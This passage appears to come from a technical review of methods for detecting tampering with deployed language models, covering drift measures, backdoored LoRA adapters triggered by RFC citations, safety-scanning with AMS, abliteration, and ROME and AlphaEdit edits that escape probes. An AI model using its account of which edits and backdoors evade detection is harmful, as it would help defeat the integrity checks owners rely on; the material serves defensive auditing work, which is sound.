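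| 8-bit quantisation | 2.1% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 6.2% | 4.2% | 9.7% |

The paper's main text gives lower Shesha figures for quantisation, 0.74% at 8 bits and 3.6% at 4 bits, without explaining the difference. Raju also doesn't specify whether the noise was added to the weights or what σ is relative to. The noise figures show how drift grows with σ, but an owner can't use them to predict the effect of a particular amount of weight noise.

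The measures use different scales, so Shesha's higher readings don't by themselves show that it is about twice as sensitive as CKA, as Raju describes it. When σ doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the Shesha reading roughly quadruples, the CKA reading rises to about 3.5 times its earlier value and the Procrustes reading only doubles. Procrustes therefore gives the highest reading for small changes and Shesha for large ones. A higher reading makes detection easier only if the same measure stays low on unmodified models, and Raju did not test unmodified models on different hardware or serving software.

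All three measures also ignore rotations that affect every vector equally. Raju attributes Shesha's higher readings to its sensitivity to rotation, but that sensitivity belongs to another version of Shesha, which compares two halves of a single model's coordinates. If a modification only rotated the last layer's vectors, the logits would change while all three drift measures stayed at zero.

### The Geometric Canary: adapters

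Raju filled the test adapters with random numbers and did not train them. Raju varied the adapters' rank first, then the scale of the numbers.

| Adapter | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, scale 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Rank 2, scale 0.01 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Rank 4, scale 0.01 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Rank 8, scale 0.01 | 2.9% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Rank 16, scale 0.01 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 7.5% |
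| Rank 32, scale 0.01 | 8.6% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| Rank 64, scale 0.01 | 15.3% | 8.8% | 13.9% |
| Rank 8, scale 0.001 | 0.06% | under 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Rank 8, scale 0.005 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Rank 8, scale 0.02 | 9.5% | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Rank 8, scale 0.05 | 30.3% | 17.6% | 23.7% |
| Rank 8, scale 0.10 | 44.2% | 32.4% | 39.4% |

For rank-8 adapters, raising the scale from 0.001 to 0.1 increased Shesha drift from 0.06% to 44.2%. A checker therefore can't tell from an adapter's rank alone whether a probe should detect it.

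Drift generally rises with rank too, although the rank-4 adapters drifted more than the rank-8 ones. Most of this rise is probably due to higher-rank adapters making larger weight changes. If the entries of A and B have a fixed spread, going from rank 1 to rank 64 multiplies the squared Frobenius norm of the weight change by 64. Shesha drift, which grows roughly with the square of a small change, rose by a factor of about 77. The experiment therefore does not contradict the equal-size comparison, in which rank has no effect on the typical movement for a random input.

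Random adapters also have no training data, so these tests can't measure how much a prompt resembling an adapter's training data would improve detection. The closest evidence in the paper comes from 23 pairs of models, most of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Shesha drift across these pairs averaged 25.1% and ranged from 10% to 42%.

These figures may not reflect the weights alone. Raju applied a chat template, which puts markers around the message, to every model that had one, so some instruction-tuned models may have received different input from their base models. One pair consists of two Pythia models trained separately on different versions of the same data. Almost all of their weights should differ, yet the drift was only 10.6%, so low drift doesn't imply a small weight change.

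### Drift without a loss of accuracy

Raju also added noise to 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors, and measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used those vectors. At σ = 0.05, accuracy had not fallen, but Procrustes drift was 7.6%. At σ = 0.10, accuracy was down by 0.4% and drift was 15.4%. A benchmark score can therefore miss changes that a direct comparison of hidden states detects easily.

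Raju counts an alarm as false if accuracy fell by less than 1%. In such cases, Procrustes raised an alarm 44% of the time, compared with 7.3% for Shesha and CKA. But these models had changed, so the alarms would be correct detections in an integrity check. Raju suggests Procrustes for security-critical uses in which any change deserves investigation.

All three measures require access to hidden states. They do not predict how often the text will change, because that also depends on how close the most likely tokens are in probability.

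### Detecting backdoors in trained adapters

Backdoored adapters can be used to test whether probes need to resemble the training data. The adapters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* classify prompts as attacks or as benign. The poisoned adapters label an attack benign when a trigger phrase precedes it. The trigger cites an RFC, one of the numbered documents that set internet standards. Clean and poisoned adapters were both about 95% accurate on ordinary prompts.

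The detector tries 21 prefixes: the trigger itself, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical standards, five strings of rare words and five claims of authority. It puts each prefix in front of the 60 attack prompts in the test set and records the share that the adapter labels benign. It calculates the mean share over all prefixes and the outlier gap, the highest share minus the mean. A backdoor that reacts to many prefixes raises the mean, while one that reacts to only a few mainly raises the gap.

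The researcher tested 4 clean and 30 poisoned adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using thresholds that flagged none of the clean ones.

| Prefixes | Detected by outlier gap | Detected by mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Without any RFC citation | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The detector doesn't need the exact trigger if the prefixes include something close to it. When the prefixes contained no RFC citation, it missed only backdoors that worked unreliably.

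The lack of false alarms is much weaker evidence, because the researcher set each threshold at the highest score of the same four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same population would have a 1 in 5 chance of scoring higher than all four. The thresholds are also very low. With 60 attack prompts, one changed answer moves a prefix's share by 1.7 percentage points, and the outlier-gap threshold is only 2.5 points. Three changed answers on one prefix could flag an otherwise normal adapter.

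The same thresholds worked on two other base models, correctly classifying one clean and six poisoned adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B and one clean and three poisoned adapters for Llama 3.2 1B. One of the detected Llama adapters had a backdoor that worked only about 30% of the time. These results suggest that the thresholds transfer between models, but two clean adapters are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

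### Which prompts are close to a trigger

In the Qwen 1.5B model, the backdoor responded mainly to the token "RFC". When the backdoor was strongly trained, unfamiliar RFC citations triggered it 96% of the time, compared with 17% for identically structured citations of other standards, such as ISO.

The Llama adapters, trained on the same data, instead learned to respond to the trigger's opening word, "per". In the two adapters with strong backdoors, prefixes beginning with those letters activated the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other prefixes. Even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" did so at least 85% of the time, probably because the tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into several tokens, the first of which is also "per".

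A checker therefore cannot tell from meaning alone which prompts are close to an adapter's training data. Prefixes containing RFC citations suit one base model, and prefixes starting with "per" suit another. When the researcher tried a longer trigger made of common words, no other category of prefix activated the backdoor, and the outlier gap failed completely without the trigger.

This fits the calculation for low-rank changes, in which a few inputs produce a large effect and most produce little. The detector records only the final label, so the other prefixes may also have changed the model's responses without being detected. An owner with a trusted copy of the adapter could compare log-probabilities and might see smaller differences.

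### Detection from adapter weights

A checker who has the adapter file can look for a backdoor without running the model. *Token-Level Generalization* computes the Frobenius norm of BA for each of the 196 matrices, divides each norm by the square root of the number of entries, and takes the standard deviation of the results. In Qwen 1.5B, this number separated the 4 clean adapters from all 30 poisoned ones, including those that the prefixes without RFC citations missed. However, the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

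The same statistic failed on Qwen 7B, where its AUC was 0.65. The random seed at the start of training affected the weights more than the backdoor did. The best of the 19 statistics tested had an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters. On Llama 1B, the average norm worked and the standard deviation did not, though that test had only six adapters. Thresholds also depended on rank. The threshold for rank 16 flagged no adapters at rank 8, clean or poisoned, and every adapter at rank 32.

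Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, report much better results with a trained classifier. They worked with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they calculated:

- the largest singular value;
- the Frobenius norm;
- the largest singular value's share of the total;
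- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

These give 20 numbers per adapter. For each of the three base models, the researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. None of the three classifiers made an error in testing.

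The test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would recognise an unfamiliar backdoor. The classifier raised no false alarms on 150 benign adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%. At that rate, if 1 in 1,000 adapters on a public site had a backdoor, it would flag about 20 benign adapters for every backdoored one.

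The two studies disagree about which weight features best detect backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that norms and the largest singular value were the weakest features, and that the shares, entropy and kurtosis were more useful. In *Token-Level Generalization*, norms were the strongest and most measures of concentration did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the Qwen 1.5B backdoors mostly altered the MLP matrices, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not examine. Another is that their benign adapters covered many tasks instead of one. Whatever the reason, a checker needs to recalibrate a weight-based detector for each base model and adapter type.

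The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to its effect. In one poisoned Qwen adapter, the researcher replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean adapter, four layers at a time. Replacing the outputs of the MLP's final matrices cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to as little as 3%, yet poisoning had increased the norms of these matrices less than those of the other two kinds of MLP matrix.

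These methods need the adapter file, which a remote customer rarely has. After an operator merges an adapter into the model, an owner with both sets of weights can still recover BA, up to rounding error, by subtracting the original matrix from the merged one. That owner could already detect the change by comparing file hashes, but the weight statistics would help to investigate it.

### AMS: checking for altered safety training

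*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) introduces AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), a tool that reads hidden states to detect whether someone has weakened a model's safety training. It uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override instructions, and requests that the model should refuse. Each pair contains an unsafe prompt and a safe one, such as a question about building an explosive device and another about building a birdhouse.

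For each concept, AMS averages the hidden states for the unsafe prompts and for the safe ones, and draws a direction from one average to the other. It projects every hidden state onto that direction and calculates

separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean projections of the unsafe and safe prompts, and σ is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups.

Tier 1 needs no reference model and treats a separation above 3.5 as normal, 2.0 to 3.5 as weakened, and below 2.0 as a sign that safety training is missing. Tier 2 compares the model with a trusted copy and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between their directions falls below 0.8 or the separation changes by more than 20%.

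Messenger tested 14 models: seven instruction-tuned models, two base models, three "uncensored" fine-tunes and two "abliterated" models, in which somebody had edited the weights to suppress refusals. The table shows half of them, with separations for harmful content. The last column shows how often each model complied with 20 harmful requests.

| Model | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
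| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Abliterated version of that model | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of that model | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Abliterated version of that model | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |

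To test the thresholds, Messenger left out one model at a time, recalculated the thresholds from the others and classified the missing model. This gave the right category for 10 of 14 models, or 71%. With so few models, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 88%.

The separation scores are uncertain too. Messenger resampled the 16 prompt pairs to get a 95% interval for each model and concept. The median interval was 3.4 wide, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the threshold of 3.5. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 8.37 on harmful content, above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. AMS uses the same prompts to choose the direction and measure the separation, which tends to exaggerate the separation.

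Tier 1 missed both the abliterated Gemma model and DarkIdol. Messenger reports that Tier 2 caught the Gemma model, but the model's average similarity to the original (0.83) and its change in separation (about 15%) were both within the stated limits. Similarity fell to 0.70 in some layers, so the outcome depends on which layer the checker uses. DarkIdol also passed Tier 2, although it complied with almost every harmful request.

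An integrity check could use much stricter limits. When Messenger scanned an unmodified Llama model again, every measurement matched exactly. DarkIdol's separation was about 4% below its parent's, which might be enough to flag it when repeat scans are this stable. In an earlier test, 4-bit quantisation lowered the separation by 4.4%, so a strict limit would flag quantised copies as well. The check would show that the weights had changed, but not whether the change had weakened the model's safety training.

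### A detected adapter need not be harmful

Harmless adapters can also leave clear traces in ordinary text. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with LoRA. They multiplied each adapter by a factor α between 0.05 and 1 and trained classifiers to tell the adapted model's answers from the base model's using only the text. The classifiers became more accurate as α increased.

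The classifiers were much worse at telling neighbouring strengths apart, such as α = 0.8 and α = 1. For Llama, accuracy mostly stayed close to 50%. So if the approved model already includes an adapter, text alone may not show that someone has strengthened it.

In the backdoor study, most of a poisoned adapter's weight change also served its legitimate task. On average, poisoning increased the norms of the most affected group of matrices by only 2.9%. If a server was supposed to run only the base model, a sensitive probe set could correctly flag the clean adapter as readily as the poisoned one.

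AMS shows the reverse problem with Mistral 7B Instruct. Tier 1 put the model in its most serious category, and the model did comply with 95% of the harmful requests. But it was the developer's ordinary release, so there were no unauthorised changes for an owner to find.

To show that an adapter is harmful, a checker needs evidence of what the adapter does, such as a prefix that reliably makes a security classifier accept attacks. The size of the difference in the responses is not enough, because a planned update can cause as large a difference as an attacker's adapter.

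## Edits confined to one layer or component

An adapter or Gaussian noise usually changes matrices throughout the model, so almost every prompt passes through some altered weights. A localised edit leaves nearly all the weights unchanged, and the model's output on a probe can change only if computing it uses the edited weights. The table gives the size of each component in Llama 3 8B and the prompts that a change there can affect.

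| Component | Share of weights | Prompts that a change can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 6.5% | Those containing the edited token |
| Query and key matrices | 8.4% | Those with at least two different tokens |
| Value and output matrices in attention | 8.4% | All |
| MLP matrices | 70.2% | All, but often very weakly |
| Normalisation gains | 0.003% | All |
| Final output matrix | 6.5% | Those for which the edited token is a plausible answer |

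### Embedding rows

The model uses a row of the embedding matrix only when that row's token appears in the text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a probe set containing 200 distinct tokens covers 0.16% of the rows, so it has a 0.16% chance of including a single row edited at random. If 100 random rows are edited, the chance of including at least one is about 14%. The response to a prompt without an edited token does not change, so taking more samples, lowering the temperature or comparing log-probabilities does not help.

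Covering the whole vocabulary takes 640 prompts of 200 distinct tokens each, which is a manageable number. However, tokens further from the response tend to influence it less, as the experiments with typing errors showed. A checker can counter this by asking the model to repeat the list, so that each token affects at least one word of the answer. Chat template markers appear in every conversation, so any prompt tests their embedding rows.

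Some models, particularly small ones, use the same matrix to embed the input and to compute the logits. In these models, editing one token's row also changes that token's logit for every prompt, including prompts that don't contain it. The change is still hard to detect unless the token is a plausible answer.

### Query, key, value and output matrices

A probe with only one position cannot detect a change to an attention head's query or key matrix. The head compares the query vector at one position with the key vectors at the positions it can attend to, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to 1. With only one position, the attention weight is 1 whatever the query and key matrices contain. A change to the value or output matrix can still affect the response, because the head multiplies the input by both.

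Servers usually add a start marker and a chat template to the text they receive, so even a one-token prompt rarely reaches the model as a single token. On most services, the model's outputs for B3IT's one-token prompts therefore depend on the query and key matrices.

In a model that uses rotary position embedding, repeating one token reveals nothing about the query and key matrices, however long the prompt is, unless a different token, such as a start marker, comes first. Rotary embedding affects only queries and keys, so the value vectors in the first layer are the same at every position. Attention takes a weighted average of these vectors, which gives the same vector whatever the weights are. The positions therefore stay identical through every layer.

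The way a head divides its attention also matters. Suppose that it reads two positions with value vectors v₁ and v₂ and gives the first a weight of α. If a modification changes the gap between the two attention scores by a small amount δ, the head's output moves by about

α(1 − α) · δ · (v₁ − v₂)

The factor α(1 − α) is 0.25 when the head divides its attention equally between two positions and 0.0099 when it gives one position 99%. In the second case, the output moves about 25 times less, so a checker needs about 640 times as many samples. An owner can run the reference model, read its attention weights, and choose prompts for which the heads of interest divide their attention between different words.

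### Attention in *Finite Probes Suffice*

Sarangi and colleagues make the difference between short and long probes precise. They combine the query and key matrices of a head into a score matrix M, and the value and output matrices into a matrix W. For an input X with one row per token, the head computes

softmax(XMXᵀ) · X · W

For one layer with one head and d input dimensions, d + 1 probes are enough to recover both matrices:

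1. Send d probes of one token each, where probe i has a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. The attention weight is always 1, so response i is row i of W.
2. Send one probe containing a zero vector followed by the same d tokens. Since W is now known, the response gives the attention weights.
3. Calculate each entry of M from these weights. Token i has a score of 0 against the zero vector and Mᵢⱼ against token j, so Mᵢⱼ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two weights.

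For example, if token i gives a weight of 0.4 to token j and 0.2 to the zero vector, Mᵢⱼ is ln 2, or about 0.69. The method requires W to be invertible.

With several heads, one-token probes reveal only the sum of the heads' W matrices. If someone adds a matrix to one head's W and subtracts it from another's, every one-token response stays the same. Only a prompt where the two heads attend to different positions can expose the change.

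Sarangi and colleagues prove that d(2h + 1) + 1 suitable probes are enough to check a stack of attention layers with dimension d and at most h heads per layer. For almost every reference stack, any other stack of the same shape that gives the same outputs on these probes computes the same function. With 4,096 dimensions and 32 heads, this is 266,241 probes of at most 129 tokens each. The count doesn't depend on the number of layers, because the checker reads every layer's output. If the checker read only the last layer's output in a 32-layer stack, their general theorem would require about 4.2 billion probes.

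The theorem assumes that the checker can choose any input vectors and read exact outputs at every position. Its layers have no MLP blocks, normalisation, position encoding or residual connections (which add a block's input to its output), and every token can attend to later tokens. The theorem shows which probes depend on which matrices, but it doesn't give a usable probe set for a deployed language model.

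Sarangi and colleagues trained a predictor called HiddenProbe to estimate the accuracy of small transformers from their responses to probes. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, to measure how well it ranked the models. Reading every layer gave HiddenProbe a modest advantage over ProbeGen, an earlier method that reads only final outputs. HiddenProbe scored 0.920 on models that recognise handwritten digits and 0.916 on models that classify news, compared with 0.898 and 0.885 for ProbeGen. The experiments did not test whether HiddenProbe can detect tampering.

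### ROME: an edit to one stored fact

ROME changes a fact by editing the last matrix of one MLP block. Suppose that the model should say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Let k* be the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". ROME replaces the matrix W with

W + uvᵀ

where u is the change in output that makes the model answer "Rome", and v decides which inputs receive that change. For an input k, the output moves by u multiplied by the dot product v · k. ROME scales v so that v · k* = 1, which gives the edited fact the full change. An input at right angles to v receives none.

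The obvious choice is to point v along k*, but ordinary inputs may also have large components in that direction. ROME instead uses

v = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. Of all the edits that produce the wanted answer, this one disturbs ordinary inputs least on average. Take an MLP with two uncorrelated units whose squared activations average 100 and 1 on ordinary text, and let k* be (10, 3). With v along k*, the average of (v · k)² on ordinary text is 0.84. ROME's choice is v = (0.01, 0.3), which relies mostly on the second unit, and the average falls to 0.10.

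Real MLP blocks have many more units, so the disturbance can be much smaller. If k* is typical of ordinary text, the average of (v · k)² is about 1 divided by the number of units. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 units per block, so an ordinary input typically receives about 1/120 of the change.

Suppose the edit raises the logit of "Rome" by 10 relative to "Paris", and later layers scale large and small changes by the same factor. The logit gap on an unrelated prompt then shifts by about 0.08. By the rule ln(100)/D, detecting this shift on a near-tie takes about 6,000 answers at a temperature of 1, but only about 60 at a temperature of 0.1. Log-probabilities could reveal it in one query if those of the unmodified model vary by much less than 0.08. Border inputs therefore have a reasonable chance of detecting a ROME edit even if they are unrelated to the edited fact. The average shift can mislead, though,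 because a few related prompts may account for most of it while most prompts barely change.

Benchmarks are poor at detecting the small changes that localised edits cause. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports that such edits, used to plant backdoors in small models, changed multiple-choice accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points and perplexity by 0.43%.

A direct question about an edited fact often exposes the edit in a single answer, but the checker has to guess which fact to ask about. The model's owner can at least ask about facts that someone would have a reason to falsify, such as drug doses in a medical assistant.

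Knowledge edits can also be legitimate. *FPEdit* (2025) uses them to add an ownership mark, such as the answer "MICROSOFT" to the words "MODEL OWNER". An owner who adds such a mark after recording the reference should record a new reference.

### AlphaEdit: an edit that avoids stored knowledge

AlphaEdit restricts the edit further. It collects the vectors k that enter the edited matrix for a large sample of existing knowledge, finds the directions in which these vectors have little or no component, and projects the weight change onto those directions. As a result, v · k is zero or nearly zero for every k in the sample.

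If v · k is zero at every position of a prompt, the edited matrix gives the same output as before, and so does the whole model. Near-ties and repeated queries cannot reveal the edit with such a prompt. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because AlphaEdit also treats directions with very little activity as unused. Outputs for ordinary prompts outside the sample may also change slightly.

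The projection may help a checker because it can require a larger weight change. If only a tenth of the length of k* lies in the unused directions, the change must be ten times as large to have the same effect on the edited fact as a change along k* itself. An input vector of the same length as k* that points entirely along those directions would then move ten times as far as the edited fact does. Unusual inputs, such as rare tokens or artificial embeddings, are more likely than ordinary sentences to produce such vectors. There appears to be no published test of whether these inputs reveal AlphaEdit edits.

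*Zero-Direction Probing* (Pandey, 2025) proposes recording the directions in which the reference model's hidden states are always zero on some text, then measuring how much activity the deployed model has in those directions. This method needs access to hidden states, and the paper gives only theory. It would also miss an AlphaEdit change on any text for which the edited matrix's output is unchanged, because the later activations would be unchanged too.

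One of Pandey's theorems needs correcting before anyone applies it to localised edits. The bound in its proof shows that any activity in the unused directions means the activations have changed in at least one direction, but Pandey states that they have changed in every direction. A rank-one edit is a counterexample to the stronger claim, because it changes the output of the edited matrix only along u.

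An owner who obtains the deployed weights can subtract the reference matrix to recover the edit. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that updates from methods of this kind can leak the edited data. It proposes that auditors use this leak to confirm that an edit made only the claimed corrections. It also introduces a defence, subspace camouflage, that obscures the edited subject, so a failed recovery does not prove that an edit was harmless.

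### Normalisation gains and output rows

A normalisation gain multiplies one coordinate of the hidden vector. Llama 3 8B has 65 sets of 4,096 gains, two for each layer and one before the final output matrix. Every prompt uses all of them, so the checker doesn't need to find a particular token or topic.

If all coordinates have similar sizes, raising one normalisation gain by 10% moves the normalised vector by only 0.16% of its length. A sparse-embedding probe that activates only that coordinate makes the movement in the first layer 64 times as large. The response cannot show whether someone changed the gain or the matching columns of the query, key and value matrices, because both have the same effect.

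Each row of the final output matrix affects the logit of one token. As in the two-token example, the KL divergence is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. To detect a shift of 1 in the logit at a temperature of 1, a checker needs about 37 answers if the token's probability is one half, and about nine million if it is one in a million. The token's log-probability would show the shift directly, but a list of the 20 most likely tokens will not include one that improbable.

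A prompt that asks the model to choose between two named words can give each a probability near one half, and so test both words' rows in the unembedding matrix. Covering a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens this way would take 64,000 prompts, a hundred times as many as are needed for the model to read every token once.

### Does sensitivity in one layer imply sensitivity in all?

Bai and colleagues optimise their ESF probes using only the last layer, and justify this with a proposition about the others. Let Sᵢ(x) be the size of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights of layer i. For any earlier layer i and later layer j, they claim that there are positive constants for which

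C_min · Sⱼ(x) ≤ Sᵢ(x) ≤ C_max · Sⱼ(x)

for every input x. They conclude that raising the sensitivity of one layer raises that of every other layer in proportion.

The proof assumes that each layer multiplies the length of a small signal by a factor between m and M. These factors multiply across layers, so the constants C_min and C_max contain powers of m and M. If m is 0.5 and M is 2, a signal passing through ten layers can shrink to 1/1,024 of its length or grow to 1,024 times its length. C_max is then about a million times C_min, even without the other factors in the formula.

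The proposition therefore allows two prompts like these:

| Prompt | Sensitivity of the later layer | Sensitivity of the earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 |
| B | 100 | 0.1 |

A search based on the later layer would choose B, although B is 10,000 times less sensitive in the earlier layer. To guarantee any increase in the earlier layer, the search would have to raise the later layer's sensitivity more than a millionfold. A corollary in the same paper overlooks this. It claims that an increase ρ multiplied by C_min/C_max exceeds 1 whenever ρ does, but C_min/C_max is normally below 1.

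The assumptions also fail for real models. The last matrix of an MLP block in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so it maps at least 10,240 independent directions to zero. Normalisation removes a signal that only lengthens its input vector. Either fact makes m zero, so the lower bound guarantees nothing. Residual connections carry signals around these operations, so the sensitivities of different layers may still rise together, but the proof cannot establish this because it leaves out residual connections and attention.

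Bai and colleagues support the claim with one experiment on Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They optimised an input for the last layer over 1,000 steps and tracked the gradients for the last one, two and three layers and for the whole model. The curves followed a similar trend. But the whole-model gradient includes the last layer's gradient, which the search was directly increasing, and they did not show any early layer separately. They also rescaled the curves, which hides each gradient's size.

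A second proposition links S(x), the gradient size for the whole model, to the expected change in the output probabilities. It assumes random changes spread evenly over all the weights, so it doesn't cover localised edits. Its proof also treats S(x) multiplied by the size of a small weight change as a lower bound on how far the logits move, but it is an upper bound. For example, editing the embedding of a token that doesn't appear in the input leaves the logits unchanged.

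### Measured detection by layer

The closest published evidence comes from backdoors that Bai and colleagues trained into the last three layers. The table gives detection rates with one probe. The search for the full-gradient probes used the gradient for all layers instead of the last layer's input.

| Model | ESF, first output token | ESF, first three output tokens | Full gradient, first output token |
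|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 47.6% | 62.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.6% | 79.6% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.4% | 98.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.8% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.0% | 80.6% | 74.4% |

The full-gradient probes did better on every model, although these changes were close to the output, where ESF's objective should work best. Checking three output tokens also helped and requires no new probes. With five probes, every method detected at least 99.6% of the changes.

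These rates are weak evidence about smaller edits. The last three layers of Llama 3 8B contain about 650 million weights, whereas an edit to one embedding row changes 4,096. There appear to be no published detection rates for changes confined to an early layer, a single attention or MLP matrix, an embedding row or a normalisation gain, or for edits made with ROME or AlphaEdit. Comparing ESF's results for the last three layers with those for full fine-tuning doesn't provide these rates, because full fine-tuning changes more weights overall as well as weights in earlier layers.

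Abliteration also uses rank-one edits, though it usually applies them to many matrices. It replaces each edited matrix W with W − rrᵀW, which removes a direction r associated with refusal from the matrix's output. The edit affects an input only to the extent that W would have produced output along r, so requests that the model would normally refuse are the natural probes. In Messenger's tests, abliteration raised Gemma 2 9B's compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 100%, while the model's separation score for harmful content fell only from 4.66 to 4.54. A few questions that the original model reliably refuses would have exposed this edit more clearly than the scan's main score did.

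## Deciding whether a difference is a modification

Even an unmodified model's responses vary between runs, hardware and serving software. This variation is the noise floor, and a checker has to measure it before deciding how large a difference should raise an alarm.

### Where the noise comes from

Sampling is the largest source of noise at ordinary temperatures, and collecting more answers averages it out. Rounding also causes noise, even at temperature zero. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Servers usually add in a more precise format, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

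The order of the arithmetic operations depends on how many queries the server processes together, the GPU type, how many GPUs share the model, and the kernels, which are the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes another cause of variation in outputs for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. Other users' tokens in the same batch can affect which sub-networks a token goes through. *DiFR* cites a test in which 1,000 identical queries to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

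Special kernels can make the result independent of the batch. If the hardware and software also stay fixed, the checker can test for exact equality. Most services use varied hardware and software, so a checker usually needs a statistical test.

### How large the noise is

Karvonen and colleagues measured the noise by removing the randomness of sampling. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each logit, scaled by the temperature, and taking the highest total. A verifier who has the weights and the same random seed can reproduce those totals. For each token the provider returned, the verifier calculates how far its total falls below the highest one. This margin is zero if the provider and verifier chose the same token, which happened for more than 98% of tokens when the provider used the right model and settings.

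The table gives the margins that 99% and 99.9% of tokens did not exceed. The verifier always ran the unmodified model with vLLM on a single H200 GPU.

| Provider's set-up | Llama 3.1 8B, 99% | Llama 3.1 8B, 99.9% | Qwen3 30B, 99% | Qwen3 30B, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the verifier's | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| A100 GPU | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 4.02 |
| Four H200 GPUs | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
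| Hugging Face software | 0.00 | 0.12 | 2.26 | 5.24 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.24 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.58 |
| 4-bit weights | 1.04 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 3.07 |

For Llama, new hardware or software hardly raised the noise floor, and both quantised copies produced margins well above it. For Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model, unmodified copies on an A100 or under Hugging Face's software produced larger rare margins than the 4-bit copy. A threshold measured on one model can therefore be badly wrong for another. The table leaves out tokens that the verifier's own sampling limits would have excluded. These made up 1.1% of the 4-bit Qwen copy's tokens and at most 0.24% of the unmodified copies', so they are further evidence of quantisation.

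The researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of their main baseline for Qwen because they considered the differences too large to treat as noise. An owner must likewise decide which set-ups to accept.

With Qwen3 30B, 4-bit weights could be detected from 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, but a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 could be detected with an AUC of only 0.77 from 10,000 tokens. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the temperature change. The experiments covered quantisation, sampling settings and simulated software bugs, but not adapters or edits to one layer.

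If the provider does not share its random seed, the verifier can average the log-probabilities that the reference model assigns to the returned tokens. This takes about 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect changes such as quantisation, and a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average matches. At temperature zero the original method needs no seed, but a dishonest provider could use the genuine model only for requests at that setting.

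### Measuring the noise floor

An owner with the reference weights can measure the floor as follows:

1. Fix the probes, the number of answers, the sampling settings and the statistic.
2. Run the unmodified model on every GPU type and serving program that the host may use, under light and heavy load and on different days.
3. Treat each run as a real check: compare it with the stored reference and record the statistic.
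4. Set the threshold above nearly all of these values.
5. Try the threshold on a set-up that played no part in choosing it.

If the threshold is the highest value from n checks of the unmodified model, another check of the same kind has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it. An expected false-alarm rate of 1% therefore requires 99 checks, and 0.01% requires 9,999. Resampling stored answers can simulate more checks without querying the model again, but it reproduces only the randomness of sampling, not the differences between servers or days.

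Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler method. The owner makes a small, deliberate change to one reference set-up, such as storing the attention keys and values at 8 bits, and treats any difference smaller than the one this causes as noise. This avoids testing every possible server, but a modification with a smaller effect will also go undetected.

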